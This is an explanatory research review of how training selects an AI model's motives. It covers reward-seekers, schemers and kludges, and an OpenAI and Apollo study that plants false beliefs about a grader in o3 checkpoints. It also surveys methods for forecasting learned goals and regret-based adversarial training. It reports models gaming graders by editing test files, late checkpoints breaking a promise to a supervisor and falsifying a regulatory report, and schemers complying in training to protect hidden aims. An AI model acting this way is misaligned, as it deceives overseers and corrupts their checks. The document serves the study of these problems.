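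Their example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a second model. Three types of motive are as fit as possible under this scheme. Fitness-seekers pursue reward, or something else closely tied to being selected, such as influence itself. Schemers pursue a later goal that being selected would help them reach. A "kludge" combines narrower motives that together earn full reward, such as passing tests and getting a high score from the second model.

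The intended motive falls short only where the grader makes mistakes. For example, a test might demand a wrong answer. Mallen and Shlegeris also discuss "honest tests", in which developers make a credible offer of high reward for harmful or useless behaviour. The motives would lead to roughly these choices:

| Motive | Faulty test demands a wrong answer | Honest test offers reward for harm |
|---|---|---|
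| Intended goal | Gives the right answer and loses reward | Declines |
| Reward-seeking | Gives the wrong answer | Accepts |
| Influence-seeking | Gives the wrong answer | Declines, to avoid correction |
| Scheming | Gives the wrong answer | Probably declines, for the same reason |
| Kludge | Depends on its particular motives | Depends on its particular motives |

If faulty tests are rare, the intended motive may survive training, just as a proxy goal can survive when few maze levels distinguish it from the true goal. Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Mallen and Shlegeris think that many current models finish training without some kinds of reward hacking because they never happened to try them, even though those hacks would have earned reward.

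Several motives can be equally fit, so Mallen and Shlegeris add a set of "implicit priors", their term for everything else that makes a motive more likely. Counting the possible motives favours schemers, because many different aims could lead a model to scheme. A preference for faster reasoning favours reward-seekers, because they don't have to reason from a distant aim back to the present task, and it may favour a kludge of quick habits even more. A schemer that only ever needs to earn reward could turn into a reward-seeker as its unused aim fades. Pre-training may favour the intended motive, particularly if developers describe it prominently in the pre-training text. Reward-seeking is favoured as a simple goal that needs no roundabout reasoning, but Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that this argument applies equally to several similar goals.

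Without weights for these priors, the selection model doesn't predict which motive will win, but it does imply that each new kind of training task should strengthen general motives at the expense of narrow ones. A patchwork of narrow motives gives no guidance in an unfamiliar task, while a reward-seeker can work out what the grader probably wants. Varied sequence lengths similarly weakened the positional shortcut in the transformers of Kawata and colleagues. In that study, variety favoured the rule the designer would have preferred, whereas here it may favour reward-seeking. If developers use only a few kinds of grader, one narrow motive for each may be enough.

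The definition's breadth is a weakness, because almost any result other than reward-seeking or scheming would count as a kludge, so finding one would not confirm the theory. Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that the definition can describe any behaviour as a collection of motives, each active in one context, but they count this as an advantage because it covers habits as well as goals.

A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), describes a more serious omission. A model may reflect on its own motives and revise them, and this could be the main influence on what it pursues. Copies of a model that share memories could also pass motives to one another after training. Either process could produce motives that differ from those training selected.

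### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A reward-seeker should behave differently if it comes to believe that the grader rewards something else. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies scheming in AI models, built their experiment on this idea. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's beliefs about what the grader rewards affect its behaviour.

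Such beliefs sometimes appear in a model's written reasoning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, describes a case in which a user asked a model for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. But written reasoning is an unreliable measure, since a model can act on a belief without mentioning it. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 discussed the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took an action aimed at the grader in 39–42%.

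Describing a grader's preferences in the prompt doesn't work well either, because models may recognise that they are being tested. One model in the study sided with the user because it expected the real graders to reward that, so its answer looked like the intended behaviour even though it was seeking reward.

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs through further training. They generated thousands of fictional documents, including news articles, company memos and academic papers, that presented a false claim about the grader as fact. The documents described what the grader rewarded but never how AI models responded, so that a model would have no behaviour to imitate.

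Changing one belief was not enough, because a model that learns that the grader likes a certain style of code may infer that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. The researchers saw this kind of inference in a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. After reading that European law required a style, the model concluded that the leadership must support the law, so it adopted the style.

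To prevent this, they set two authorities against each other. One copy of a model learned that the grader preferred style f and that another authority, such as users, preferred the opposite style. A second copy learned the reverse. If R is the rate at which a copy uses style f, the grader gap is

R(grader prefers f, users prefer the opposite) − R(grader prefers the opposite, users prefer f)

For example, if the first copy uses style f 90% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 60 percentage points in the grader's favour. If both use it 90% of the time, the gap is zero, because the model follows its own preference rather than either authority. A negative gap means that the model follows the users.

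The researchers chose three matters of style with no right answer: how to build a list in the programming language Python, which quotation marks to use, and whether a program should handle an error or stop. The authorities were the grader, the users, OpenAI's leadership (representing the developer) and, as a control, an invented European law. The model trained on about 4,600 documents for each side of a conflict, and the researchers matched the two sides' documents in length, tone and structure.

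### Checking the method on models with known motives

To test whether the gap measures what it should, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, a language model whose weights OpenAI has made public. One learned to please the grader, another the user, and the third OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each version's gap favoured the authority it had learned to please. The version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points in favour of the grader over the user on how to build a list.

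On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, though less than the original model did. The researchers think the training was too weak to overcome the original's lean. Comparing versions is therefore more reliable than relying on the size of any single gap, particularly since some documents may be more persuasive than others.

A better check came from two models that Redwood Research had trained independently. Both had learned to earn reward by editing the files that contained the tests. On the choice of how to build a list, the average grader gap rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in its reward-hacking version, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood already had the impression that the gpt-oss model sought reward more strongly. The fictional documents never mentioned editing test files, so learning only to edit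 those files would not explain a change in how a model built lists.

### The motive during OpenAI's training of o3

The researchers then tested four checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved at different stages, from a reinforcement learning run for o3. The run aimed only to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three matters of style, six pairs of authorities and two directions of conflict, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

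Averaged over all tasks, the gap between the grader and each other authority grew from the early to the late checkpoint, while the gaps among the other authorities changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on short programming tasks, but smaller and less certain on two of the other main task sets.

The rise might only mean that later checkpoints are better at absorbing or recalling the documents. In a forum post on the experiment, the researchers argue that this would have widened the gap for every pair, but that doesn't quite follow. If a model gives users and leadership equal weight, better recall of both preferences still leaves the gap at zero, while a small existing preference for the grader would grow. But Højmark and colleagues also examined better absorption, longer reasoning and several other explanations directly, and found that none adequately accounted for the rise.

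They then tested honesty. In one task, the model needs administrator rights to use a tool, and it can get them only by promising a supervisor never to use that tool. It can then keep the promise and fail the task, or break the promise and finish it. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

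| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before the researchers gave it any false belief. Its behaviour changed when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. It then kept its promise, even though the documents said that the leadership wanted the task finished. The early checkpoint broke its promise less often than before in both conditions, probably because all the documents drew attention to honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, gave a similar result, with a small gap early in training and a large one later.

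Each rate comes from about 300 attempts by a single trained copy. When the researchers trained a smaller model five times in one of the style settings, the rates stayed within six percentage points of each other. Fully independent runs would probably vary more, because the five sets of documents overlapped by more than 80%. But a difference of 78 points is far too large to be explained by this kind of variation.

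### What the gap reveals about the goal

This conflict test changes the model's beliefs but keeps the task the same, so the two motives would lead to different behaviour without any visible sign of a test. The result is good evidence that the late checkpoint's beliefs about its grader affected its behaviour, and that they had a larger effect than the same kind of beliefs about users or developers.

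The test also helps resolve an ambiguity that behaviour in training leaves open. Mallen and Shlegeris note that when a model loses reward for refusing to satisfy a faulty test, training might teach it to seek reward, or might only teach it that developers want faulty tests satisfied. The second kind of model still has the intended motive but is mistaken about what people want. It should change its behaviour when it learns that the developers want something else, which is what the fictional documents said.

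The gap doesn't distinguish a reward-seeker from a schemer. Both do what they believe the grader rewards, but the reward-seeker pursues reward for its own sake, while the schemer complies to protect something else. Apollo Research reported in October 2026 that another language model, GLM-5.3, sometimes considers how its actions in training will shape its later behaviour. A schemer would need to reason this way to protect its goals, but a model with good intentions might do so too, so the reasoning alone doesn't show that the model is protecting a goal.

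A small gap would also be hard to interpret. A model that showed no gap might not seek reward, or it might not have absorbed the documents. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training procedure many times before the method worked reliably, and the models did not always recall the false beliefs during complex tasks. In the discussion of the forum post, one of the researchers said that the method may fail on more capable models, which would more easily notice that the documents are false.

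The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. The run included no safety training, so the results don't establish how the finished product behaves. Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5, which a reader quotes in the same discussion, gives some evidence about a later, fully trained model. Suppressing the model's internal representations of being graded lowered its reward in training environments and reduced some habits of style and presentation that graders encourage. Anthropic found no serious increase in misaligned behaviour.

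Even a reliable gap is an average over the tasks in the test. A gap of 50 points could come from a model that follows the grader half the time in every task, or from one that always follows it in half the tasks and never in the rest. Mallen and Shlegeris cite an Anthropic model that pursued reward hacking when it wrote code but behaved as intended in ordinary conversation. A test with only coding tasks would make such a model look like a general reward-seeker, and a test with only conversations would miss its reward-seeking.

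## Predicting the choice before it shows

Developers must train a network before a conflict test can show which goal it follows. If they could predict the goal, they could change the data before paying for the training run. Predictions would also test the suspected causes more strictly, because it is easy to find a reason why a network relied on colour after seeing that it did.

Brown and Young's model receives a list of the objects one of their maze agents trained on, in order, and predicts which of two objects the agent will go to in a maze it has never seen.

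### The mazes and the training stages

Each maze is an 8 by 8 grid in which every square has a 20% chance of being a wall. The agent is a convolutional network with 4.8 million parameters, trained with PPO, and its input is an image of the whole maze. In each training stage, the goal is one kind of object, such as a red cross. Goals come in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). An agent trained only on red crosses could learn to seek red things, crosses or some mixture, so the goal is underspecified. Some stages also include a distractor, a second object that is not the goal.

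Brown and Young trained 298 agents in one or two stages. In the second stage, the agent kept its weights and learned to reach a different object. They then tested the agents on objects that could also be green, circular or shaped like a hollow diamond. Four colours and six shapes make 24 objects and 276 pairs. For every agent and every pair, they recorded how often the agent reached the first object, the second or neither.

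### Ten numbers in place of 4.8 million

Their method, which they call latent policy gradients, replaces the network with a list of ten numbers, w, and simulates how training would change them. Each object has a list φ of ten zeros and ones that marks its colour and shape. The value of an object to the agent is

v = φ · S w

where S is a fixed table that sets how quickly each feature gains value and how much of the gain spills over to other features. If the agent has to choose between objects a and b, the probability that it reaches a is

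P(a) = e^(v_a) / (e^(v_a) + e^(v_b) + 1)

The 1 stands for reaching neither object, which has a value of zero.

To simulate a training stage, the method adjusts w in small steps that make the agent more likely to reach the goal. A bonus for uncertain outcomes, weighted by τ, stops the goal's value from growing indefinitely. Without a distractor, the value settles at 1/τ. The next stage starts from the w that the previous stage produced.

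The table S, the weight τ and the starting value of w contain 57 numbers in total, which are the same for all agents. Brown and Young adjusted these numbers until the simulated choices matched the real ones as closely as possible. After that, the model needs only the list of training objects to make a forecast for a new agent.

For an agent trained on red crosses alone, the fitted value of a red cross rises from −1.38 to 1.43, a gain of about 2.82. Objects that share a feature with a red cross gain part of that amount.

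| Object | Value before training | Share of the gain | Value after training | Predicted chance of being reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue cross | −1.19 | 63% | 0.57 | 57% |
| Red plus | −1.84 | 29% | −1.02 | 12% |

In the remaining episodes, the agent should reach neither.

The forecast favours shape here because the cross is by far the strongest feature in the fitted table, with a strength of 8.9, compared with 4.5 for red. But the diamond has a strength of only 3.5, and an agent trained on red diamonds did prefer red things to diamonds. These agents therefore rely on shape over colour on average, but not in every case. Black is weaker still, at 1.6, probably because the walls are black too. The spillover also matters, since training on diamonds, for example, raises the value of circles, although no agent trained on a circle.

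### Why an earlier goal persists

An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds. To check whether this was general, Brown and Young compared pairs of training histories that differed in one feature of the first goal. Agents that had trained on a feature in the first stage valued it much more than agents that had trained on a different one in its place.

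In the model, this happens because the second stage changes w in a single direction, and only until the new goal is valuable enough. If blue diamonds never appear in that stage, going to them never reduces the reward, so the reward provides no signal to remove the old preference. The goal is again underspecified, but the agent now starts with a preference of its own.

The first stage can also limit what the second one teaches. Suppose an agent trains on red diamonds and then on red crosses. After the first stage, a red cross already has a value of about −0.04, so the second stage has only about half as much to add as it would in a new agent. The fitted numbers divide the final value as follows:

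| Training | Value of "red" | Value of "cross" |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | −0.19 | 1.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.15 | 0.28 |

Both agents value a red cross at 1.43 and would do equally well in training, but the first seeks crosses and the second seeks red things. The real agents showed the same pattern. When the old and new goals shared a feature, agents came to value that feature more and learned much less about the new feature. Some agents' rewards did not dip when the goal changed, because the agents were already pursuing the shared feature.

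This resembles gradient starvation, except that a feature the agent already knows takes the place of the easy feature. Brown and Young also compare it to blocking, a classic finding about animals. An animal that has learned to expect food after a light learns little about a bell that later accompanies the light.

### How accurate the forecasts are

Brown and Young scored forecasts by Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities match the observed ones exactly. They compared the full model with simpler versions and with a baseline that gives all three outcomes equal chances. In the first column of results, the test agents had training histories that the researchers left out of the fitting. In the other two, the fitting included no agents with the test agents' kind of training.

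| Model | Histories left out of the fitting | Two stages, after fitting on one | Distractors, after fitting without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| No spillover between features | 0.179 | 0.207 | 0.176 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal chances | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

When an agent preferred one object of a pair by at least ten percentage points, the full model predicted the preferred object 87.71% of the time. The version that used only the last stage was right 77.28% of the time. Both figures come from agents used in the fitting, but this probably inflates the full model's accuracy very little, since its 57 parameters were fitted to more than 80,000 test results. Its divergence was also almost the same for agents included in the fitting and agents left out.

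The full model could still be improved: its divergence is 0.151, while fitting a separate score for every object to each agent's own choices gives 0.092 on the same data. Part of the gap comes from the model's assumption that an object's value is the sum of a value for its colour and a value for its shape. The best possible scores of that form reach only 0.125, so some agents must value particular combinations of colour and shape.

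The comparison with the last-stage model is strong evidence that an agent's whole training history affects its goal. The evidence that the order of the stages matters is weaker. On the held-out histories, knowing the order improved the forecasts by less than the standard error. It helped more when one-stage agents were used to forecast two-stage ones, and reversing the stages often changed the agents' behaviour considerably, but only when the two goals shared a feature.

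The unfamiliar kinds of training still used the same mazes, colours and shapes. The table S has no entry for a star or for a goal such as "the nearest object", and nobody has tried the method on another type of network or a longer series of stages. Brown and Young also trained each agent with a single random seed, and the forecast depends only on the training history, so it can't account for differences between seeds. In the yellow-line mazes of Ramanauskas and Şimşek, agents that differed only in the seed ended up with opposite preferences. A forecast of this kind could at best have predicted the proportion of those agents with each preference.

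### How easily a network can extract a feature

A pre-trained language model has learned from a vast body of text that nobody could describe as a list of goals. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) instead examined the resulting model. They measured each feature's extractability, which is how easily the model can learn to detect it, and used this to predict which feature the model would come to rely on during fine-tuning.

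Their measure is description length, which *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) explains using two people, Alice and Bob. Both have the model's internal representations of some sentences, but only Alice knows which sentences have the feature. She wants to send Bob the yes-or-no labels in as few bits as possible. She sends the first few at one bit each. Both then train the same classifier on those labels, and Alice uses its predictions to encode the next batch. If the classifier gives the correct label probability p, that label takes −log₂ p bits. They retrain on all the labels sent so far and repeat until Bob has the full set.

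Suppose there are eight labels, and that one feature is easy to learn and the other hard:

| Labels | Easy feature: probability of the correct label | Cost | Hard feature: probability of the correct label | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 2 | No classifier yet | 2 bits | No classifier yet | 2 bits |
| Next 2 | 0.9 | 0.30 bits | 0.5 | 2 bits |
| Last 4 | 0.99 | 0.06 bits | 0.6 | 2.95 bits |
| Total | | 2.36 bits | | 6.95 bits |

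A classifier's final accuracy can hide such differences. Voita and Titov trained one classifier to identify parts of speech from the lowest layer of a language model called ELMo, and another to predict tags that they had assigned to each word at random. The second was more accurate (96.3% against 93.7%), but its labels took 302,000 bits to send, compared with 173,000 for the parts of speech.

Lovering and colleagues divide the description length of the shortcut by that of the intended feature. If the easy feature in the example is the shortcut, the ratio is 2.36 / 6.95, or 0.34. The lower the ratio, the more separating examples the model should need before it adopts the intended feature.

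They tested this on 20 sets of English sentences, which the models had to sort into grammatical and ungrammatical. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" is grammatical because "ever" falls within the scope of "no", but a model could also classify it correctly by checking for any negative word. "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" separates the two rules, since it contains "not" but is ungrammatical. For each set, the researchers found the smallest share of separating sentences in the training data, from 0% to 50%, at which the fine-tuned model was almost perfect.

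This share tended to fall as the ratio rose. The rank correlation, which would be −1 if the two orders were exactly opposite, was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the intended feature was easier to extract than the shortcut, models adopted it even if no training sentence separated the two. A model may be able to learn one feature but learn a competing one faster, which helps explain why the models of Warstadt and colleagues could detect linguistic features long before they relied on them.

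Lovering and colleagues measured extractability by letting training change all of the model's weights, so they were in effect measuring how fast fine-tuning learns each feature alone. That makes the forecast closer to the outcome than it sounds. It could still have failed, because a feature that is quick to learn alone may not be the one the model relies on when it can also learn another. The same is true of the forecast from the smallest ResNet able to learn each visual cue. Lovering and colleagues found a correlation, and they say that they have not shown a causal link. They did not make a feature easier to extract and then check whether the model's choice changed.

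The same measure works when the fine-tuning uses reinforcement learning. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews. They rewarded positive text if the prompt had a certain feature and negative text if it did not. In one task, the intended feature was a rating above six out of ten, and the shortcut was the word "review" in front of the rating. Even when no training prompt separated the two features, the reward on test prompts that did was higher in tasks where the intended feature was relatively easy to extract. In three of the tasks, ordered from the easiest intended feature to the hardest, separating prompts had to make up 1%, 5% and 50% of the training prompts for the model to learn to ignore the shortcut when it appeared alone. These figures exclude runs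 that failed on ordinary prompts.

All these models are small and old. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) studied eleven more recent models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They tested 70 relations, such as the one between a place and its continent. For that relation, they assigned each continent an arbitrary animal, taught a model that Paris goes with "crab", and tested whether it would also answer "crab" for Munich. Before this training, they measured how well a simple linear classifier could read the original relation from the model's activations. Within each model, this predicted how well the new relation would generalise, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92. How well the model could recall the original facts was less predictive. These results support the idea that how a model stores its knowledge affects what it learns from fine-tuning,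 although the experiment did not compare two competing rules.

### Adding the data to the model

Measuring extractability requires knowing which two features to compare, but in subliminal learning, people cannot see what in the teacher's output passes on its preference. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast such effects from the data and the model alone.

They take a copy of the model that has had its pre-training but not the planned fine-tuning, and run every training example through it. At each layer, they average the activations at the last token (the last word or piece of a word) to get a vector h. They then ask the same copy test questions, such as "What is your favorite animal?", and change its activations a at each layer to

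a + α·h

where α sets the strength. The share of answers that mention pandas is the forecast for the fine-tuned model.

The training examples came from models instructed to love pandas, New York City, Ronald Reagan or the UK. Wang and colleagues removed every example with a visible connection to the subject. A keyword search and another language model, GPT-4o, then found nothing suspicious. For the model Qwen3-14B, the results were:

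| Subject | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK are close to the results. The forecast for Reagan has the right direction but misses most of the effect, and the one for New York has the wrong direction. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, mentioned pandas in 63.4% of its answers after fine-tuning, while the forecast was 23.2%.

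Even the good forecasts are weaker evidence than they seem, because Wang and colleagues tried values of α from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. They describe this as choosing the largest α at which the model still writes coherently and the preference shows most. Selecting for the strongest preference can hardly forecast a fall, which may be why the forecast failed for New York. Fine-tuning on ordinary data also lowered the New York figure, to 0.8%, so the drop had little to do with the hidden preference. For Reagan, no choice of α would have helped much. In a separate test with up to 256 training examples, the rate peaked at 21.4% when α was 2 and fell when α was 3, as the answers turned into nonsense.

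The method raised no false alarms on ordinary data, but this result also depends on a threshold that Wang and colleagues set separately for each model and task. They recorded a forecast as zero if it differed from the original rate by less than that threshold.

They also forecast how often fine-tuned models would comply with harmful requests. The forecasts had the right direction for all four data sets, although the actual changes were only about one to seven percentage points. For one set, made up of harmless instructions on safety topics, adding the average activations with α = 2 raised the compliance rate from 40.75% to 47.25%, and subtracting them at the same strength raised it to 48.00%. Subtracting should have lowered the rate if the average carried a specific signal about compliance, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the model.

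The method takes roughly a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning. For now, it works better for flagging a suspicious data set than for predicting how strong a preference will become.

### What each forecast needs

The three approaches differ in how much a developer must already know.

| Forecast | Candidates named in advance | Earlier trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Brown and Young | A colour and a shape for every object | Many agents, to fit the 57 numbers |
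| Lovering and colleagues | Two rival features, with examples that separate them | None to compare the features, but several to estimate how many separating examples a model needs |
| Wang and colleagues | Only a question to ask the model | None in principle, but some to find a reliable way of setting α |

Naming the candidate goals is often the hardest part. In the yellow-line mazes, nobody would have listed "visible in the green colour grid" as a possible goal before seeing the agents behave strangely. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automatic search for candidates in text data. On a standard task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the search listed ten possible shortcuts, such as how many words the sentences share. Tests on trained classifiers then confirmed that both architectures studied used six of them, and that BERT alone used another three. The search can run before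 training, but the tests need a trained classifier. The search also looks for features associated with particular labels, so it may miss a rule that fits the data but doesn't stand out statistically.

In *TuneAhead*, Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) used more than 1,300 fine-tuning runs to train a predictor of a model's performance from a description of its data and a short trial run. Even a perfect forecast of performance on data that fit two rules would not show which rule the model follows.

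A developer who has examples that separate two features can also use them more directly, by adding them to the training data. Measuring extractability first still helps estimate how many to add.

Wang and colleagues' approach requires the least, and an open question about a favourite animal could in principle reveal a preference that nobody suspected. But every example in their biased training sets came from a model with the preference in question. They have not yet tested the method on a mix of these and ordinary examples, which a developer checking a large data set would be more likely to have.

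## Searching for the situations that separate the goals

Often nobody knows the likely proxy goal in advance, and the training data may already contain separating examples that are too rare to have much effect. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied a way to find such examples automatically. While the agent trains, a second program, the adversary, looks for levels where the agent falls far short of the best possible score, and the agent then trains more on those levels.

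### Regret

The shortfall from the best possible score is the agent's regret. If V(π, θ) is the expected total reward, or return, of policy π in level θ, the regret is

G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

where the maximum covers all possible policies π′.

In the corner maze of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, reaching the cheese earns a reward of 1, which shrinks by 0.1% for each step after the first. If the shortest path to the cheese takes 20 steps, the best return is 0.999^19, or about 0.98. A mouse that goes to the corner and stays there earns nothing when the cheese is elsewhere, so its regret is about 0.98. When the cheese is in the corner, the same mouse takes a shortest path to it, so its regret is zero.

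Regret is therefore high where following the proxy loses the agent reward, and researchers can calculate it without specifying the proxy. It is also high where the agent lacks skill. Other researchers had already used regret to choose levels that would teach agents new skills efficiently.

A low score is a worse guide than high regret. If walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, every policy scores zero, so the mouse's regret is also zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried an adversary that looked for levels with low scores. In the corner maze, typically about 80% of the levels it stored were impossible to solve, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels. The agents did badly even in ordinary levels.

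### An average and a worst case

Ordinary training maximises the average return over a fixed mix of levels. The theorem about rare separating levels rests on a simple bound. With returns between 0 and 1 and a share α of separating levels,

V(proxy policy) ≥ V(best policy) − α

If α is no larger than the training tolerance ε, training may therefore end with the proxy policy. For example, if 0.5% of the levels separate the goals and the tolerance is 1%, the proxy policy's average loss is at most 0.005, half the tolerance. If 90% of the levels separate the goals once the agent is in use, and the policy loses more than 0.8 in each of those levels, its average loss is more than 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

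The second theorem concerns training that minimises the worst case instead of the average. The objective, called minimax expected regret, is to find the policy π that minimises

max G(π, Λ)

where Λ is a mix of levels and the maximum covers all possible mixes. If the agent can see everything relevant about the level it is in, a single policy can be optimal in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of this minimum has a regret of at most ε on every mix, including the mix Λ_use that it meets in use:

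V(π, Λ_use) ≥ max V(π′, Λ_use) − ε

With a tolerance of 1%, the average loss in use is at most 0.01 instead of 0.72. The proxy policy in the example does not qualify, because its regret would exceed 0.8 on a mix containing only separating levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that any policy within ε of the best on every mix is within ε of the lowest worst-case regret.

The proof is short because a policy with almost no regret in the worst case does well everywhere almost by definition. The hard part is getting training to find such a policy, and coming within 1% in the worst case is much harder than coming within 1% on average. The guarantee also covers only levels that the adversary could have chosen.

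It weakens when the agent can't see everything it needs to know. If two levels look identical but require different moves, no policy can be optimal in both, so some regret is unavoidable. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that learning can then stall, because the adversary keeps choosing levels where regret cannot fall further, even though the agent could still improve in others. If the unavoidable regret is 0.3 in the worst case and zero in the levels the agent meets in use, a policy with a tolerance of 0.01 may lose up to 0.31 in the levels it meets in use. The paper proposes a stricter objective that keeps the agent learning once the worst-case regret can't fall further.

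### Three mazes and three ways to choose levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three games on grids of 13 by 13 squares with randomly placed walls.

| Game | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Ordinary levels | Separating levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese on a random square |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish on the same square | Cheese and dish placed separately |
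| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

A few levels in the last column do not separate the goals, for instance because walls block the way to the cheese. In the dish game, the episode ends as soon as the mouse reaches either object, so a mouse that goes to the dish first cannot get the cheese.

The researchers trained all the agents with PPO and compared three ways of choosing the levels. The first was the usual method, random sampling from a fixed mix. The second was replay, in which the adversary estimates the agent's regret on newly sampled levels and stores the 4,096 levels with the highest estimates. The agent trains only on stored levels, so a separating level has to be sampled by chance before the agent can train on it.

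The third was replay with edits. After the agent trains on some stored levels, the adversary makes 12 random changes to each, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting square, and estimates the regret of the new versions. In the main experiments, these edits never moved the cheese or the dish and never changed the number of keys or chests, so they could turn one separating level into many similar ones but could not create one from an ordinary level.

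The adversary estimates regret in each level by subtracting the agent's recent average return from the best possible return. In some runs, the researchers calculated the best possible return exactly. For the cheese games, they found the shortest path. For keys and chests, they compared 21,600 possible orders of picking up three keys and opening three chests. In other runs, the adversary used the highest return the agent had ever achieved in that level in place of the best possible return, which requires no special knowledge of the game.

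### How rare is too rare

The researchers varied the share of separating levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested the trained agents on separating levels. With random sampling, agents needed about 10% to learn the intended goal in the corner maze and in keys and chests, and about 1% in the dish game. Below these shares, they still did well in ordinary levels, but in separating levels they went to the corner or the dish, or carried too many keys, so they had kept their skill but learned the wrong goal. In CoinRun, 2% had been enough, so the threshold depends on the game.

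Availability affects which goal an agent learns. The cheese and the dish play symmetrical roles in the dish game, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave the dish an advantage by including its position six times in the agent's input and the cheese's position only once. With only one copy of the dish's position, even agents trained by random sampling did fairly well with few separating levels. Extra copies made these agents much more likely to pursue the dish. The copies don't make the dish a better guide to the reward, so this is good evidence that availability matters. Hermann and colleagues had shown the same for classifiers. Agents trained with an adversary did about equally well however many copies there were.

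Longer training also helps, but only up to a point. In the dish game with a share of 0.1%, agents trained by random sampling gradually stopped pursuing the dish as training continued past the usual 200 million steps. With lower shares, they still performed worse after 1.5 billion steps than agents trained by most of the adversarial methods did after 200 million.

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, offer a theory of how rarity and training time might trade off. They study an idealised learner that weighs a policy's regret against its complexity. Their measure of complexity depends on how much of the weight space near a solution does almost as well, so it is related to the volumes that Valle Pérez and colleagues studied. The learner prefers a simple policy with more regret until it has seen n* episodes, where

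n* / log n* = (difference in complexity) / (difference in regret)

Suppose the intended policy is 200 units more complex than the proxy policy, and that following the proxy loses 0.01 per episode on average. The learner then switches to the intended policy after about 250,000 episodes. If separating levels are ten times rarer, the average loss falls to 0.001 and the learner switches after about 3 million episodes.

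To test the predicted order, Elliott and colleagues trained agents in a corner maze without inner walls, where the cheese was on a random square in 40–70% of episodes. At first, the agents moved up or left with equal probability. In most settings, they then headed for the top left, passing through the cheese if it was on the way, and later went straight to the cheese. In 25 runs with one of these settings, the three stages had average complexities of 28, 126 and 329.

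These results support the idea that agents learn simple policies first and can spend a long time on a proxy before they learn the intended goal. They don't test the formula when separating levels are rare, which is where it matters most, and nobody has worked out how n* relates to the length of a real training run. If the theory is right, an adversary that raises the share of separating levels makes the proxy perform worse in training, so the agent switches to the intended goal sooner.

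### What the adversaries achieved

In the corner maze, every adversarial method led to the intended goal when 1% of the sampled levels separated the goals, and some worked at lower shares too. The most successful combination, replay with edits and exact calculation of the best return, worked well in all three games at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000. A training run in the corner maze samples roughly 1.6 million new levels, so at that share only about 16 of them separate the goals. The adversary can store those levels and fill its collection with edited copies.

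Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried levels that separate the goals but keep the cheese within a certain distance of the corner. Random sampling failed at every distance, but agents trained with an adversary sometimes learned to find cheese anywhere in the maze. No method was perfect. Maps of performance by cheese position showed that some agents did well in most of a maze but failed when the cheese was on particular squares.

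The adversarial methods took about twice as long to run, 80 minutes instead of 40 in the cheese games, because they also require playing levels just to estimate regret. The results with longer training suggest that using the extra time for random sampling would not have helped as much.

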